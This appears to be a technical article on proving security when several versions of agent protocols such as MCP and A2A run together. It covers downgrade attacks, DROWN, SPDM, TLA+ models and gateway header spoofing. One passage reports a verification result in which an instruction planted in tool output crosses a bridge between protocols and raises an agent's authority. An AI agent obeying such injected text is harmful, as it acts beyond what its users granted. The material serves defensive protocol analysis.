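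MCPS also negotiates its own use during `initialize`, which modern MCP doesn't have. The August draft came out more than three weeks after the new version and still uses 2025-03-26 in its examples. Until a later draft adds another way to negotiate, two programs can use these signatures only over a legacy version of MCP. As with the choice between `auto` and `pinned`, if the server's reply doesn't mention MCPS, the client either continues without verification or disconnects, depending on the minimum level its operator has set.

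### What a fallback actually loses

A downgrade harms only the guarantees that the new version has and the old one lacks:

lost = { *G* : *M*<sub>new</sub> ⊨ *G* and *M*<sub>old</sub> ⊭ *G* }.

For MCP, this set depends on which legacy version the parties fall back to. Since version 2025-06-18, servers have had to reject tokens meant for another server, according to *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* (2026). Falling back to that version or to 2025-11-25 therefore keeps this guarantee, but falling back to 2025-03-26 does not.

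The fallback may reach an old version. In the legacy handshake, the client proposes a version and the server can counter with another, so a relay that can alter messages could push both parties to an older one. Over HTTP, a client may go back to the transport of 2024-11-05, a version with no authorization framework. Setting a minimum version limits how far the fallback can go. In the TypeScript SDK, the `supportedProtocolVersions` option controls which legacy versions a client offers. Leaving out versions before 2025-06-18 keeps the token guarantee and cuts off only servers that support only those older versions.

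The new check on who issued a login code is less exposed to version fallback than you would expect from the specification's version history. In the TypeScript SDK, developers turn on the July 2026 authorization checks separately from choosing a protocol version, and the checks then apply to both older and modern connections. A fallback therefore doesn't remove checks that a developer has enabled, but a client that connects with the modern version isn't protected by them until they are turned on.

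A fallback does lose the rule that headers must match the body. That rule lets a gateway apply its policy to the tool name in the header without reading the body. Legacy servers don't check that the two match, so a malicious client could send a legacy request with a harmless tool name in the header and a destructive tool in the body. A gateway that trusted the header would let it through. Protecting the negotiation wouldn't help, because the client chooses the old version. Model Context Protocol advises gateways that rely on these headers to reject requests with an older version or no version.

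Some guarantees, such as the single use of approvals, are stronger in the legacy version. For a refund tool that depends on single-use approvals, falling back to the legacy version could remove a weakness, and an attacker would have more to gain from keeping both parties on the new version.

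## Proving that two versions are safe when they share keys, tokens and servers

Even when a client and a server correctly agree on the new version, an attacker can open a separate connection to the same server using the old version. If both versions use the same key, the attacker may be able to use what it obtains over the old connection to attack the new one. Proving each version secure separately doesn't rule out this attack, and neither does proving that nobody can force a downgrade.

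Suppose a client has one signing key. In the old version, it logs in by signing a random value chosen by the server. The new version adds refunds, and the client signs a hash of each refund once the user has approved it.

```
old:  server -> client : random value c
      client -> server : sign(c)

new:  client -> server : refund r, sign(hash(r))    after the user approves r
```

The guarantee is that the server pays only refunds the user has approved. The new version meets it on its own, and the old version meets it trivially because it has no refunds. But an attacker can break it by running an old server and waiting for the client to log in. Instead of the random value the client expects to sign, the attacker sends the hash of a refund that the user has never seen. A hash looks random, so the client signs it. The attacker then sends the refund and the signature to the real server, which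 pays.

Proving that the old version satisfies the invariant (*M*<sub>old</sub> ⊨ Inv) and that the new version does too (*M*<sub>new</sub> ⊨ Inv) does not prove that the invariant holds when both versions run at once and share their keys (*M*<sub>old</sub> ∥ *M*<sub>new</sub> ⊨ Inv).

*Protocol Interactions and the Chosen Protocol Attack* (Kelsey, Schneier and Wagner, 1998) describes the deliberate form of this attack, in which the attacker designs a second protocol that uses the same keys as the target and gets people to run it. The second protocol can be very strong when examined alone. When a protocol changes version, the attacker doesn't have to design a second one, because the old version already has the keys and its messages tend to resemble the new ones.

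In *Feasibility of multi-protocol attacks*, Cremers (2006) checked 30 protocols from the research literature for attacks that become possible when protocols share keys and run in the same environment. He found attacks on 23 of them. These were published designs, not a sample of deployed software, so the figure doesn't measure how often real upgrades go wrong. But one of the attack patterns he described is a protocol update, where some people install a repaired version and keep their old keys while others still run the broken one.

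### How SSL 2.0 exposed TLS

In 2016, some web servers still accepted SSL 2.0, which browsers had long stopped using, and used the same RSA key for it and for TLS. *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) used SSL 2.0 to decrypt recorded TLS connections.

The attack targets TLS connections in which the client encrypts a secret with the server's RSA key. The attacker records about 1,000 of these connections and alters the encrypted secrets so that some of them may pass as SSL 2.0 messages. The attacker then sends an altered message to the server twice over SSL 2.0. If the message decrypts to the right format, the server uses the key inside it both times; otherwise, it makes up a different random key each time. SSL 2.0's export-grade encryption has only 40 secret bits, so the attacker can find both keys by trying every possibility and check whether they match. Each result reveals a little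 about the encrypted secret, and after enough results the attacker can decrypt one of the recorded connections.

The typical attack in *DROWN* needed 40,000 SSL 2.0 connections and about 2⁵⁰ steps of computation, which took under eight hours on rented machines and cost $440. A scan of the internet found 33% of HTTPS servers vulnerable. Many were exposed through another machine, since a web server with SSL 2.0 switched off was still at risk if a mail server with the same key accepted SSL 2.0.

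The victim's browser requested TLS and got it, and never made an SSL 2.0 connection. The attack was therefore not a downgrade, and none of the negotiation defences would have detected it. Aviram and colleagues concluded that browsers could do nothing practical about the attack and that only server operators could stop it.

### Disjoint encryption

In 2000, Joshua Guttman and Javier Thayer proved that two protocols don't affect each other's guarantees if they use encryption in ways that don't overlap. A simplified and slightly stricter form of their condition is enough for comparing versions. Let Made(*v*) be the encrypted or signed messages that honest parties running version *v* can create with the shared keys, and Taken(*v*) the ones they will decrypt or accept. The condition is

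Made(old) ∩ Taken(new) = ∅ and Made(new) ∩ Taken(old) = ∅.

The refund attack breaks the first half because an old client can create a signature that the new server accepts. The second half stops an attacker from getting an old server to decrypt a message encrypted under the new version.

One way to meet the condition is to include the version in everything the client signs. The old client now signs ("v1", c), the new client signs ("v2", hash(r)), and each server checks the label. The guarantee then has a short proof, which assumes that the key never leaves the client, nobody can forge a signature, and no two refunds have the same hash.

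1. Suppose the server pays a refund *r* that the user didn't approve. It must have accepted a signature on ("v2", hash(*r*)).
2. Nobody can forge signatures, so the client made this one.
3. The client didn't make it under the old version, because everything it signs there begins with "v1", whatever value the attacker sends.
4. The client therefore made it under the new version, where it signs only after the user approves. This contradicts step 1.

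The general theorem relies on the new version's existing security proof but doesn't depend on that proof's details. The argument starts with any attack on the two versions running together and deletes every step that belongs to the old version. Some later steps may have used values that the deleted steps supplied. If those values were unprotected, the attacker can make up replacements. If they were encrypted or signed with a shared key, the new version would never have accepted them, because the two versions' sets of encrypted and signed values don't overlap. The remaining steps form an attack on the new version alone, which the existing proof rules out. The argument also requires that the old version never reveal a shared key.

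Véronique Cortier and Stéphanie Delaune developed the labelling approach into a theorem in 2009. If every encrypted message carries a tag that identifies its protocol, and no protocol reveals the shared long-term keys, a protocol that is secure alone stays secure when it runs alongside the others. The result covers secrecy and several forms of authentication.

During a migration, nobody can add tags to old software that is already installed. Tagging only the new version isn't always enough. If the old client signs any value it receives, the attacker can send it ("v2", hash(r)) and get a signature that the new server accepts. The designers of TLS 1.3 faced a similar problem. In TLS 1.2, the data the server signs begins with two random values of 32 bytes each, and an attacker posing as a client chooses the first. A TLS 1.3 server therefore signs data that begins with 64 spaces, followed by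 text that names the version. The attacker can supply the first 32 spaces, but a TLS 1.2 server would have to pick the other 32 at random.

Tags also depend on ideal cryptography, and DROWN shows how that assumption can fail. The secret that a TLS client encrypts already begins with a version number, and its format differs from SSL 2.0's. In a symbolic model, the two sets of messages would not overlap, but with the RSA encryption that TLS used, an attacker could turn one kind of message into the other without knowing its contents. Giving each version its own key avoids both problems and satisfies the disjointness condition without any need to compare messages.

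### Conditions on behaviour

Disjointness is stricter than necessary. Suppose the old version also supported refunds and signed them in the same form, again only after the user approved. The guarantee would still hold, even though the messages would overlap completely.

Protocol Composition Logic, which Anupam Datta, John Mitchell and colleagues developed in the 2000s, lets a verifier prove that two versions are safe together even when they share keys. A proof in this logic lists the facts about honest parties that it relies on, such as "a client signs hash(*r*) only after the user approves *r*". To add another version, the verifier checks each of its steps against the list. An old version passes if it signs approved refunds but fails if it signs arbitrary values. In 2005, researchers used the logic to prove a Wi-Fi security standard and TLS secure separately, then combined the proofs. This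 method is more flexible than checking tags, but the verifier has to understand what the old version does, not just its message formats.

*Universal composability*, introduced by Ran Canetti in 2001, gives the strongest guarantee. The prover compares the protocol with an imaginary trusted service that does the same job perfectly, and shows that nothing outside, including any other protocol running at the same time, can distinguish the two. A protocol that passes this test stays secure even alongside versions that don't exist yet. The basic theorem requires each session to have its own secrets, which rules out a server that uses one signing key across sessions. Canetti and Tal Rabin extended it to shared signing keys in 2003 by including a session identifier in each signature, another form of tagging. The proofs are difficult, and protocols not designed for this test often fail it for reasons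 that have little to do with practical attacks.

### SPDM, where separate proofs missed an attack

Industrial protocols often meet none of these conditions. SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, lets hardware components verify each other's identity and firmware and set up an encrypted session. Intel, NVIDIA, Google and many others support it. The parties can agree on session keys through a Diffie-Hellman exchange or derive them from a key they already share.

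SPDM takes design ideas from TLS 1.3 (Cremers, Dax and Naska, *Formal Analysis of SPDM*, 2023), but the proofs for TLS don't apply to it. According to Dax's *Advancing Security Protocol Verification* (2025), SPDM's state machines are much more complex, with loops, optional stages and session resets. The researchers first modeled parts of the protocol separately. They couldn't combine the results with an existing composition theorem, because some exclude protocols that share cryptographic material and others can't handle the state that SPDM's parts share. So they merged the parts into one Tamarin model.

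In the merged model, Tamarin found an attack that used both ways of agreeing on keys. Cremers, Dax and Naska (2025) report in *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* that an attacker on the network could switch modes partway through setting up a session and completely break authentication in the mode that uses an existing shared key. The attack worked on the official reference software, and the consortium behind SPDM registered it as a critical vulnerability with a severity of 9 out of 10. The researchers then proved that a corrected protocol has no attacks of this kind, and their correction is now in the standard.

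The merged model has 71 rules and 42 lemmas, and its longest proof search took 261 steps. The Tamarin model of TLS 1.3 has 63 rules. A complete model of two MCP versions therefore seems feasible, since MCP leaves most of its cryptography to TLS and OAuth, although the number of rules is only a rough guide to difficulty.

How the researchers wrote the model also mattered. A model can describe each party as a program with a fixed order of steps, or as separate rules that can each apply whenever their conditions are met. Dax believes they would most likely have missed the attack using the first style, because a fixed order leaves out the switch the attacker makes. Someone modelling a dual-era MCP server could easily make the same mistake by writing one program for legacy connections and another for modern ones. The model should let either kind of request arrive at any time.

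Both modes belong to SPDM 1.2, so this is not a result about two versions. But the cause, one program handling two sets of rules with shared state, would be the same in a version change.

### Assumptions that depend on each other

When two versions share state, each one's security proof usually has to assume that the other's guarantees hold. Suppose a dual-era server has one handler for legacy requests and one for modern requests, and each keeps a table of what the user has approved. When a user switches to a newer client, the modern handler copies approvals from the legacy table, and when the user switches back, the legacy handler copies approvals from the modern table. Let *G*<sub>old</sub> mean that the legacy table contains only approvals the user actually gave, and let *G*<sub>new</sub> mean the same for the modern table.

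Each handler keeps its own table correct if the other table is correct. That sounds like enough, but it is circular. The two statements

*G*<sub>new</sub> ⇒ *G*<sub>old</sub> and *G*<sub>old</sub> ⇒ *G*<sub>new</sub>

are both true when both tables are full of false approvals.

Abadi and Lamport, in *Conjoining Specifications* (1995), showed how to make such an argument sound in the logic behind TLA+. Each handler has to keep its guarantee for at least one step longer than the other keeps its own:

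- if *G*<sub>new</sub> has held up to step *n*, then *G*<sub>old</sub> holds up to step *n* + 1;
- if *G*<sub>old</sub> has held up to step *n*, then *G*<sub>new</sub> holds up to step *n* + 1.

Both tables start empty, so both guarantees hold at first. If a false approval ever appeared, one of the handlers must have written the first one. Until then, both tables contained only real approvals, so that handler's assumption held and it should have kept its guarantee for one more step. It therefore can't have written the false approval.

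The argument assumes that there is a first violation and that one handler caused it. No single step may change both tables, therefore, and the guarantees must be safety properties. The argument fails for guarantees that something will eventually happen. Suppose the legacy and modern handlers each wait for the other to revoke a credential before revoking it themselves. Each will eventually revoke the credential if the other does, but both can wait forever. Proving that revocation happens requires one handler to act without waiting for the other.

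To check one handler, the verifier replaces the other with a much simpler model that may take any step its guarantee allows. This keeps each model small, and it also determines how much of the work survives an update. Suppose only the modern handler changes:

| Change in the modern handler | What to prove again |
|---|---|
| New code, same assumption and guarantee | The modern handler |
| It now assumes more | The modern handler, and that the legacy handler guarantees the extra assumption |
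| It now guarantees less | The modern handler and everything that relied on the old guarantee |
| It now writes to another shared variable | The modern handler and every guarantee about that variable |

In the first row, the proof for the legacy handler still holds even though the handler runs beside different code. Most version changes won't let a proof carry over this easily, because a new version of a specification often changes what one part may assume about another.

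Disjoint messages save even more work. When MCP's sixth version arrives, someone who relies on disjointness has to prove that version safe on its own and compare its messages with those of each of the five earlier versions. If every version has its own tag or keys, the comparison only has to check that the new tag or keys aren't already in use.

### Tokens with and without an audience

MCP itself doesn't sign anything, so its versions mostly share tokens. The June 2025 version has rules that tie each token to one server, but the March 2025 version does not. A server that still supports its oldest clients may therefore check the *audience*, the server named in the token, on its new path but not on its old one, with each path still following its own specification.

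Suppose Ana's employer has one authorization server for all its tools. She uses two MCP servers, a file server S and a third-party server E, which turns out to be malicious. The guarantee is that S never acts on a token issued for another server:

Effect at S under token *t* ⇒ audience[*t*] ∈ {S, none}.

The model below, made up for illustration, represents a token by its audience. `tokens` holds the tokens issued to Ana's clients, and `acted` holds those S has acted on. Anyone may present a token, since E sees every token Ana sends it. `\cup` adds an element to a set, `\E` means "for some", and `\notin` means "is not in".

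```
Init     == tokens = {} /\ acted = {}
IssueOld == tokens' = tokens \cup {"none"} /\ acted' = acted
IssueNew == \E a \in {"S", "E"} : tokens' = tokens \cup {a} /\ acted' = acted
UseOld   == \E a \in tokens : acted' = acted \cup {a} /\ tokens' = tokens
UseNew   == "S" \in tokens /\ acted' = acted \cup {"S"} /\ tokens' = tokens
Safe     == "E" \notin acted
```

With only the old steps, three states are reachable and `Safe` holds in all of them, because no token names a server. With only the new steps, six are reachable and `Safe` holds again, this time because S checks the audience. With all four steps, there are 27 reachable states, and `Safe` fails in nine. The shortest counterexample has two steps, `IssueNew` for E and then `UseOld`:

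```
Ana's client -> E : request with a token for E
E            -> S : request in the March 2025 format, with the same token
S                 : acts for Ana
```

Ana's client is up to date and has never used the old path. The old version still harms her, as in DROWN, and she can't prevent this by changing her own settings.

The smallest repair is for the old path to reject a token that names a different server while still accepting tokens that name none. In the model, only one step changes:

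```
UseOld == \E a \in tokens \ {"E"} : acted' = acted \cup {a} /\ tokens' = tokens
```

`Safe` now holds in all 18 reachable states. It is also inductive, because `acted` starts empty, the two `Issue` steps don't change it, `UseNew` adds only "S", and the repaired `UseOld` never adds "E". The proof therefore works for a model of any size, including any number of other servers. Only the part about `UseOld` is new.

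The repair protects Ana only if all her tokens name a server. If she also connects to E with an old client, E receives a token without an audience, and S will accept it on the old path. `Safe` doesn't count this as a violation, because it allows "none". A stronger guarantee would require S to act only on tokens that Ana's client sent to S or requested for S. The model would then have to record where each token went. No check at S could enforce this guarantee, because a token without an audience doesn't show which server it was meant for.

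The same problem can affect someone who uses only new clients. If the authorization server ignores the field in which the client names the tool server, it issues a token without an audience. S would refuse that token on its new path, but E can present it on the old one. The proof needs an explicit assumption that the authorization server sets the token's audience from this field, and an operator should test this before relying on it.

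An operator who needs the stronger guarantee has to either refuse tokens without an audience or make sure that E never gets one that S accepts. To keep such tokens from E, the operator could set up a separate authorization server for S's old clients, which is the token equivalent of giving each version its own key. S would then accept tokens without an audience only from that server.

### What models of joined protocols found

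The closest check of this kind on real agent protocols is by Zheng and colleagues, who used AgentThread to join protocols in pairs. They took the steps already extracted for each protocol, gave the two sets separate names to avoid clashes, and added steps for the *bridge*, the software that carries information from one protocol to the other. A list of permissions limits what each bridge may do. For instance, it can show an agent a tool's output only if it has permission to write to that agent's context.

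They checked 43 security obligations in eight joined models, and TLC found counterexamples to 30.

| Joined protocols | Obligations | Counterexamples | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 9 | 7 | The bridge raises an agent's authority |
| MCP and MCP, in a chain | 7 | 5 | Injected text and trust pass along the chain |
| MCP and Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 4 | Injected text leads to actions on the user's machine |
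| A2A and Agent Communication Protocol | 5 | 3 | The protocols define authority differently |
| MCP and Agent Communication Protocol | 4 | 3 | An action bypasses consent |
| Agent Network Protocol and MCP | 4 | 3 | A verified identity doesn't make content safe |
| Agent Network Protocol and A2A | 4 | 3 | A verified identity doesn't limit delegation |
| A2A and A2A, federated | 4 | 2 | Delegated authority grows between groups of agents |

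Of the 43 obligations, 31 test whether joining the protocols opens a path for an attack. The other 12 test whether the bridge stays within its permissions, for example that it doesn't invent a login or hide a record of delegation. Including these 12 may partly explain why the failure rate is lower than in the earlier work by Zheng and Zhang, where 20 of 21 invariants failed. Another 40 checks tested whether the models were well formed. All passed, and Zheng and colleagues left them out of the count.

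One program often calls tools over MCP and hands out work to other agents over A2A. In the counterexample, a tool returns text containing a planted instruction, and nothing removes the instruction before the text reaches the bridge between the two protocols. The bridge then gives an A2A agent more authority than the agent was originally granted. Neither protocol logs what happens at the bridge, so no complete record of this exists.

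The trace joins two known weaknesses, since each protocol had already failed the relevant check by itself, MCP on tool output and A2A on delegation. Zheng and colleagues present it as a failure that neither protocol shows alone, which is true only of the whole path. The refund and token examples are different because they start from two versions that each pass. To find out how much of the danger comes from combining the protocols, a verifier would repair one at a time and run the model again.

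None of the eight models contains two versions of one protocol. AgentThread had one set of records for each protocol, so the same rules apply at both ends in the chain of MCP servers and the federation of A2A agents. The 30 counterexamples show that checks on single protocols can miss paths through the software between them, and a dual-era server or a gateway between MCP versions is software of that kind. But they don't establish that any pair of MCP versions is unsafe, and 30 out of 43 can't be used to estimate how often such a pair would fail.

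The method could carry over to versions if the model kept a single variable for each item the versions share. Separate names suit two products that exchange information only through a bridge, but two versions of MCP on one server may use the same tokens, approvals and stored data. If someone split `tokens` in the model above into `old_tokens` and `new_tokens`, `UseOld` would have access only to tokens from old clients, and the counterexample would disappear. Before joining two versions, the modeller therefore has to list everything that the running software shares between them.

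A failure between two versions of one protocol should be easier to fix than a failure between two protocols. Zheng and colleagues found that no protocol makes anyone responsible for the security of the bridge, so nobody is obliged to act on their findings. The same maintainers write every version of MCP, so they could require a server that supports several versions to apply the newest token checks to all of them. They could test the wording of that requirement with a model like the one above before publishing it.

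## Checking fleets that run several versions at once

The developers of a dual-era server can read all of its code, but in a larger deployment, different teams run the clients, servers and gateways and upgrade them on their own schedules. Suppose a company has an agent that pays invoices. One client reaches it over A2A 0.3 and another over A2A 1.0. The agent runs as several copies, or *replicas*, that share a task database, and the operator upgrades them one at a time. The company also uses a supplier's agent that supports only 0.3, so it runs a gateway that translates its 1.0 client's requests to 0.3.

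*The A2A 1.0 Milestone* reports tests of six such pairings with the Python SDK. Each combined a 0.3 or 1.0 client with a 0.3 server, a 1.0 server, or a 1.0 server with its 0.3 compatibility mode switched on. Five worked, but the 0.3 client couldn't use a 1.0 server with compatibility mode off, which is the default. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a 0.3 client gets a `VersionNotSupportedError` in this situation. In the test, the client failed earlier, while reading the agent card, because version 1.0 had moved the `url` field.

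The agent in these tests only returned a greeting, so the results don't cover paused tasks, credentials or signed cards. The results also depend on the SDK. For example, Quarkus, a Java framework project, announced that the first alpha of the Java SDK for 1.0 deliberately dropped compatibility with 0.3.

The 1.0 client needed no special setting to reach the 0.3 server, because its library translates the messages. Translation can therefore happen in a client's library, a server's library or a gateway, so a model of the fleet needs a translation step in each of these places.

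### What a translation has to preserve

| | A2A 0.3 | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Method for sending a message | `message/send` | `SendMessage` |
| Marker for text | `kind` field with the value `text` | A field named `text` |
| Sender's role | `user` | `ROLE_USER` |
| Task waiting for a credential | `auth-required` | `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` |
| Agent's address | `url` at the top of the card | Inside each entry of `supportedInterfaces` |

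A translator that copied state names from the Python SDK's migration guide would send a state that 0.3 agents don't recognize. The guide writes the 0.3 state as `auth_required`, because Python names can't contain hyphens, but *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* describes the old values as hyphenated.

A translator *T* from 1.0 to 0.3 is faithful if, for every message *m*, it either rejects *m* or satisfies

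meaning<sub>0.3</sub>(*T*(*m*)) = meaning<sub>1.0</sub>(*m*).

A message's meaning comes from the dictionaries that map each version's messages to neutral events such as `Approve(p, op, x)`. This meaning includes the principal and the authority behind a request, which a gateway can easily change. If a gateway logs in to the supplier's agent with one account for all its clients, the agent treats Alice and Bob as the same principal, so its check that Alice owns a task will also pass for Bob.

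MuleSoft's *A2A v1 to v0.3 Transcoder Policy* describes a real gateway of this kind. The gateway converts method names, message parts, states, errors and agent cards, but rejects some requests, including `ListTasks`, which has no JSON-RPC equivalent in 0.3. Rejecting the request is safer than emulating it, because a gateway that kept its own list of tasks would have to enforce the 1.0 rule that callers see only the tasks they may access.

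The gateway also rejects every method for setting up *push notifications*, the messages an agent sends to a client's web address when a task changes. This is probably because the messages go straight from the agent to the client, so the gateway can't translate them. But a 1.0 client can also put a push address in its first `SendMessage` request, as Ghumare shows. MuleSoft lists the rejected methods but doesn't explain what happens to that field, so an operator should test it.

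Tests of translation code often convert a message to the other version and back, which catches lost data but can miss a wrong translation. *feat(compat): legacy v0.3 protocol models, conversion logic and utilities* (bartek-w, 2026) added the Python SDK's conversion code with tests like this. If the code swapped `failed` and `rejected` in both directions, every round trip would succeed, but a client on the other version would misread the outcome. File contents carry the same risk, because developers using the 0.3 SDK encode files as base64 text themselves, while those using the 1.0 SDK supply raw bytes. An automated reviewer flagged critical bugs in the draft code for converting file contents.

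### A paused task and a signed card

A2A's migration guide shows that the 0.3 SDK already had a state for pausing a task to wait for a credential, although Ghumare lists that state among the additions in 1.0. A translator can therefore map the 1.0 state to an exact counterpart in 0.3.

The rules attached to the state are harder to carry over. In 1.0, an agent must not assume that a credential obtained during one pause covers later messages in the same task. No message field expresses this rule, so if the supplier's 0.3 agent reuses the credential, every translated message still looks correct. The model should therefore give each agent the rules of the version it runs, even when its clients see messages in another version.

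A gateway can't convert a signed agent card to another protocol version and keep the signature valid. Suppose the supplier signs its 0.3 card and the gateway converts the card to 1.0. The signature covers the exact contents of the 0.3 card, so it doesn't match the converted one, and the gateway can't re-sign the card as the supplier because it doesn't have the supplier's key.

| What the gateway does with the signature | What the 1.0 client learns |
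|---|---|
| Keeps it | The signature is invalid |
| Removes it | The card is unsigned |
| Signs the converted card with its own key | The gateway vouches for the card |

Signing again can be acceptable if the gateway first verifies the supplier's signature and the client trusts the gateway. The guarantee then depends on the gateway, so the model has to include the gateway as a trusted party.

Compatibility mode has a related problem, because a 1.0 server in this mode serves one card with both versions' fields. *feat(compat): AgentCard backward compatibility helpers and tests* (bartek-w, 2026) added code that inserts the 0.3 fields, such as `url`, into the 1.0 card when the server sends it. A developer who signs the 1.0 card therefore signs it before those fields are added.

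A client that checks the signature against everything it received will reject this card. A client that ignores the added fields will accept the signature, which is safe if it takes the agent's address from the signed `supportedInterfaces` list rather than from `url`, which an attacker can change without invalidating the signature. bartek-w checked that SDK version 0.3.24 could read the combined cards but doesn't describe a test with signed ones.

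AG2's *card signing* describes a safeguard against a similar mistake. The agent framework will not build a server if that would require changing a card the developer has already signed. An operator can also publish and sign a separate card for each of two versions. Vectara's *A2A Protocol* documents a running service that places a 0.3 card at the standard discovery address.

### Two readings of one request

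The unsafe client in the card example verifies one field and acts on another. Modern MCP can fail in the same way, because clients copy parts of each message body into HTTP headers for gateways to read. The network company Akamai warned that mismatches between the headers and the body can bypass security controls, according to SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026).

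```
header:  Mcp-Name: get_weather
body:    "method": "tools/call", "name": "delete_file"
```

As with the legacy request described earlier, the gateway approves the harmless tool and the server runs the other. The invariant that rules this out concerns every request *r* that a server carries out and every field *f* that the gateway used in its decision:

read<sub>gateway</sub>(*r*, *f*) = read<sub>server</sub>(*r*, *f*).

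Model Context Protocol requires any modern server that processes the body to compare it with the headers. The comparison covers the protocol version, the method, the name of the tool and any tool arguments that the server has asked clients to copy into headers. If a required header is missing or a value differs, the server must reject the request with a 400 error and the code -32020. The gateway's policy then holds for everything the server executes, provided nothing changes the headers on the way to the server. The gateway may still have logged the false name or counted it towards a limit before the server rejected the request.

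A gateway and a server can interpret the same header differently, even when the header matches the request body. Clients may encode a tool name in base64, and servers must decode it before comparing it with the body. Suppose a gateway blocks `delete_file` by looking for that text in the header. A malicious client can encode the name even though it doesn't need to. The gateway then finds no match and forwards the request. The decoded header matches the body, so the server deletes the file. The specification requires gateways that inspect these values to decode them too, so the gateway is at fault, and no check at the server would reveal this.

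Numbers can cause the same trouble. The specification recommends that servers treat `42` and `42.0` as equal. If a gateway limits requests per customer number and compares the numbers as text, a client could get a separate allowance for each way of writing the same number.

Legacy servers don't have to make this comparison, but he-yufeng, in *fix*, proposed that the Python SDK at least reject an `initialize` request whose header and body versions differ. he-yufeng proposed the same for the Go SDK, whose server accepted such requests.

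Servers that support both eras can also apply different rules to the same request. In an example from Oracle, a Java server uses its modern path only if the version header is exactly 2026-07-28. The Model Context Protocol's TypeScript SDK chooses the path from the request body instead. If a proxy removes the header from a modern request, the Java server sends the request to its legacy path, while the TypeScript server sends it to its modern path, which should reject it. If both servers are behind one address, the result depends on which one receives the request. The fleet therefore needs another invariant: all servers that could receive a request either apply the same version's rules or reject it.

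A client can misinterpret a correct rejection if it and the server were built from different drafts. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the mismatch code was originally -32001. If a server built from the earlier text returns that code, a client that recognizes only -32020 may treat the server as a legacy one and fall back to the old handshake.

### Counting the configurations

If an endpoint uses one of *v* versions and has *e* independent optional extensions, it has *v* × 2<sup>*e*</sup> possible settings. A client and a server together have the square of that number.

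| Versions | Optional extensions | Settings per endpoint | Client-server pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 16 | 256 |
| 5 | 3 | 40 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 10 | 5,120 | 26,214,400 |

The top row corresponds to A2A 0.3 and 1.0 with three optional capabilities (streaming, push notifications and an extended card for authenticated callers). The other rows use MCP's five versions. Adding a gateway with 40 settings of its own turns the 1,600 pairs into 64,000 combinations. If endpoints can support several versions, the 31 possible sets of versions counted earlier replace the 5 single versions, and three extensions then give 61,504 pairs. Rules that make one option depend on another reduce these numbers.

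*Symmetry* reduces the number of cases to check when several parties behave identically. Ten replicas that can each run 0.3 or 1.0 have 1,024 possible assignments, but if the replicas are interchangeable, only the number on each version matters, which leaves 11 cases. TLC can apply this reduction when the modeller declares a set of interchangeable values. The declaration has to be true, so the set can't include a replica that an attacker controls. TLC's symmetry reduction is also unsafe for checking guarantees that something eventually happens.

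### Checking a whole family in one search

The remaining methods come from product-line engineering and software testing, not from research on agent protocols. In 2010, Andreas Classen and colleagues introduced *featured transition systems* to model families of products that share most of their behaviour, such as cars with different optional equipment. Each is a state machine in which every step has a condition that specifies which options allow it. A *family-based* model checker searches the state machine once and records which combinations of options can reach each state.

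For example, an A2A 0.3 agent sends push notifications containing the whole task to the client's address, while a 1.0 agent sends the same events it would send in a stream. ishymko, in *[Feat]: 0.3 compatibility*, the issue that defines the Python SDK's compatibility mode, puts converting these messages outside its scope, and A2A's package page for the SDK still refers developers to that issue. A 0.3 client may therefore be unable to read a notification from a 1.0 server, even with compatibility mode on. If the client can't read a notification that a task is waiting for a credential, it doesn't find out that the agent is waiting.

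With two client versions, two server versions and push notifications on or off, there are eight configurations. The search keeps track of them like this:

```
step                                  condition               configurations left
task pauses for a credential          none                    8
server sends a 1.0 notification       push on, server 1.0     2
client discards it as unreadable      client 0.3              1
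```

The search finds that the failure occurs if push notifications are on, the server uses 1.0 and the client uses 0.3. Adding five yes-or-no options unrelated to notifications would raise the number of configurations to 256, but the search would still visit the same states, and this single condition would cover all 32 configurations that fail.

In 2011, Classen and colleagues reported that a version of their method was more than a hundred times faster, for certain properties, than checking every product separately. The speedup comes from steps that the products share, so it is smaller when most options affect most steps. It may differ for MCP or A2A and would need to be measured there.

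TLC doesn't support featured transition systems directly, but a modeller can get some of the benefit by leaving an option unset until a step depends on it and letting that step choose the value. If every option has a value in the starting state, as in the model of version fallback, TLC repeats the shared steps for each configuration.

*Pairwise analysis* checks a selection of configurations that includes every combination of values for any two options. For ten yes-or-no options, six configurations are enough, compared with 1,024 in total. For the 1,600 MCP pairs, as few as 25 would do. But four configurations that cover every pair of settings in the push example can still miss the failure:

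| Client | Server | Push notifications | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | On | Client reads the notification |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | Off | Client asks for the task's state |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | Off | Client asks for the task's state |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | On | Client reads the notification |

The table doesn't include the failing combination of a 0.3 client, a 1.0 server and push notifications. In 2004, Richard Kuhn and colleagues found that one or two settings were enough to trigger 93% of the failures they studied in a NASA database but only 70% of those in a web server. Failures between versions may often depend on three settings, because they involve an old party, a new party and a feature on which the versions differ. Attackers also choose their configurations, so they can look for ones that a pairwise check left out. Checking every combination of three settings would have caught the push failure,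 and when there are many options it still takes far fewer runs than checking every full configuration.

### Upgrading while a task waits

The configurations discussed so far stay fixed during a run, but an agent may pause a task and resume it after a software upgrade. The plan for moving kagent, an open-source system for running agents, to A2A 1.0 accounts for this. In *add docs for a2a migration*, Chiang divides the upgrade into releases that change what the controllers, the programs that store tasks, can read and write.

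| kagent release | Stored tasks it can read | Format it writes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Old | Old |
| 0.10 | Old and 1.0 | Old |
| 0.11 | Old and 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.12 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In this plan, messages and stored tasks are versioned separately. The `A2A-Version` header determines the message format, and a database column determines which parser reads the task. A 0.3 client can therefore ask about a task that a controller stored in 1.0 format, and the controller converts the answer to 0.3 format.

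The model below has two controllers, `a` and `b`, and one stored task. The numbers 9 to 12 stand for the four releases.

```
Reads(v)  == IF v = 9 THEN {"old"} ELSE
             IF v = 12 THEN {"new"} ELSE {"old", "new"}
Writes(v) == IF v < 11 THEN "old" ELSE "new"
```

Init      == a = 9 /\ b = 9 /\ row = "old"
UpgradeA  == /\ a < 12 /\ a <= b
             /\ (a = 11 => row = "new")
             /\ a' = a + 1 /\ b' = b /\ row' = row
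UpgradeB  == /\ b < 12 /\ b <= a
             /\ (b = 11 => row = "new")
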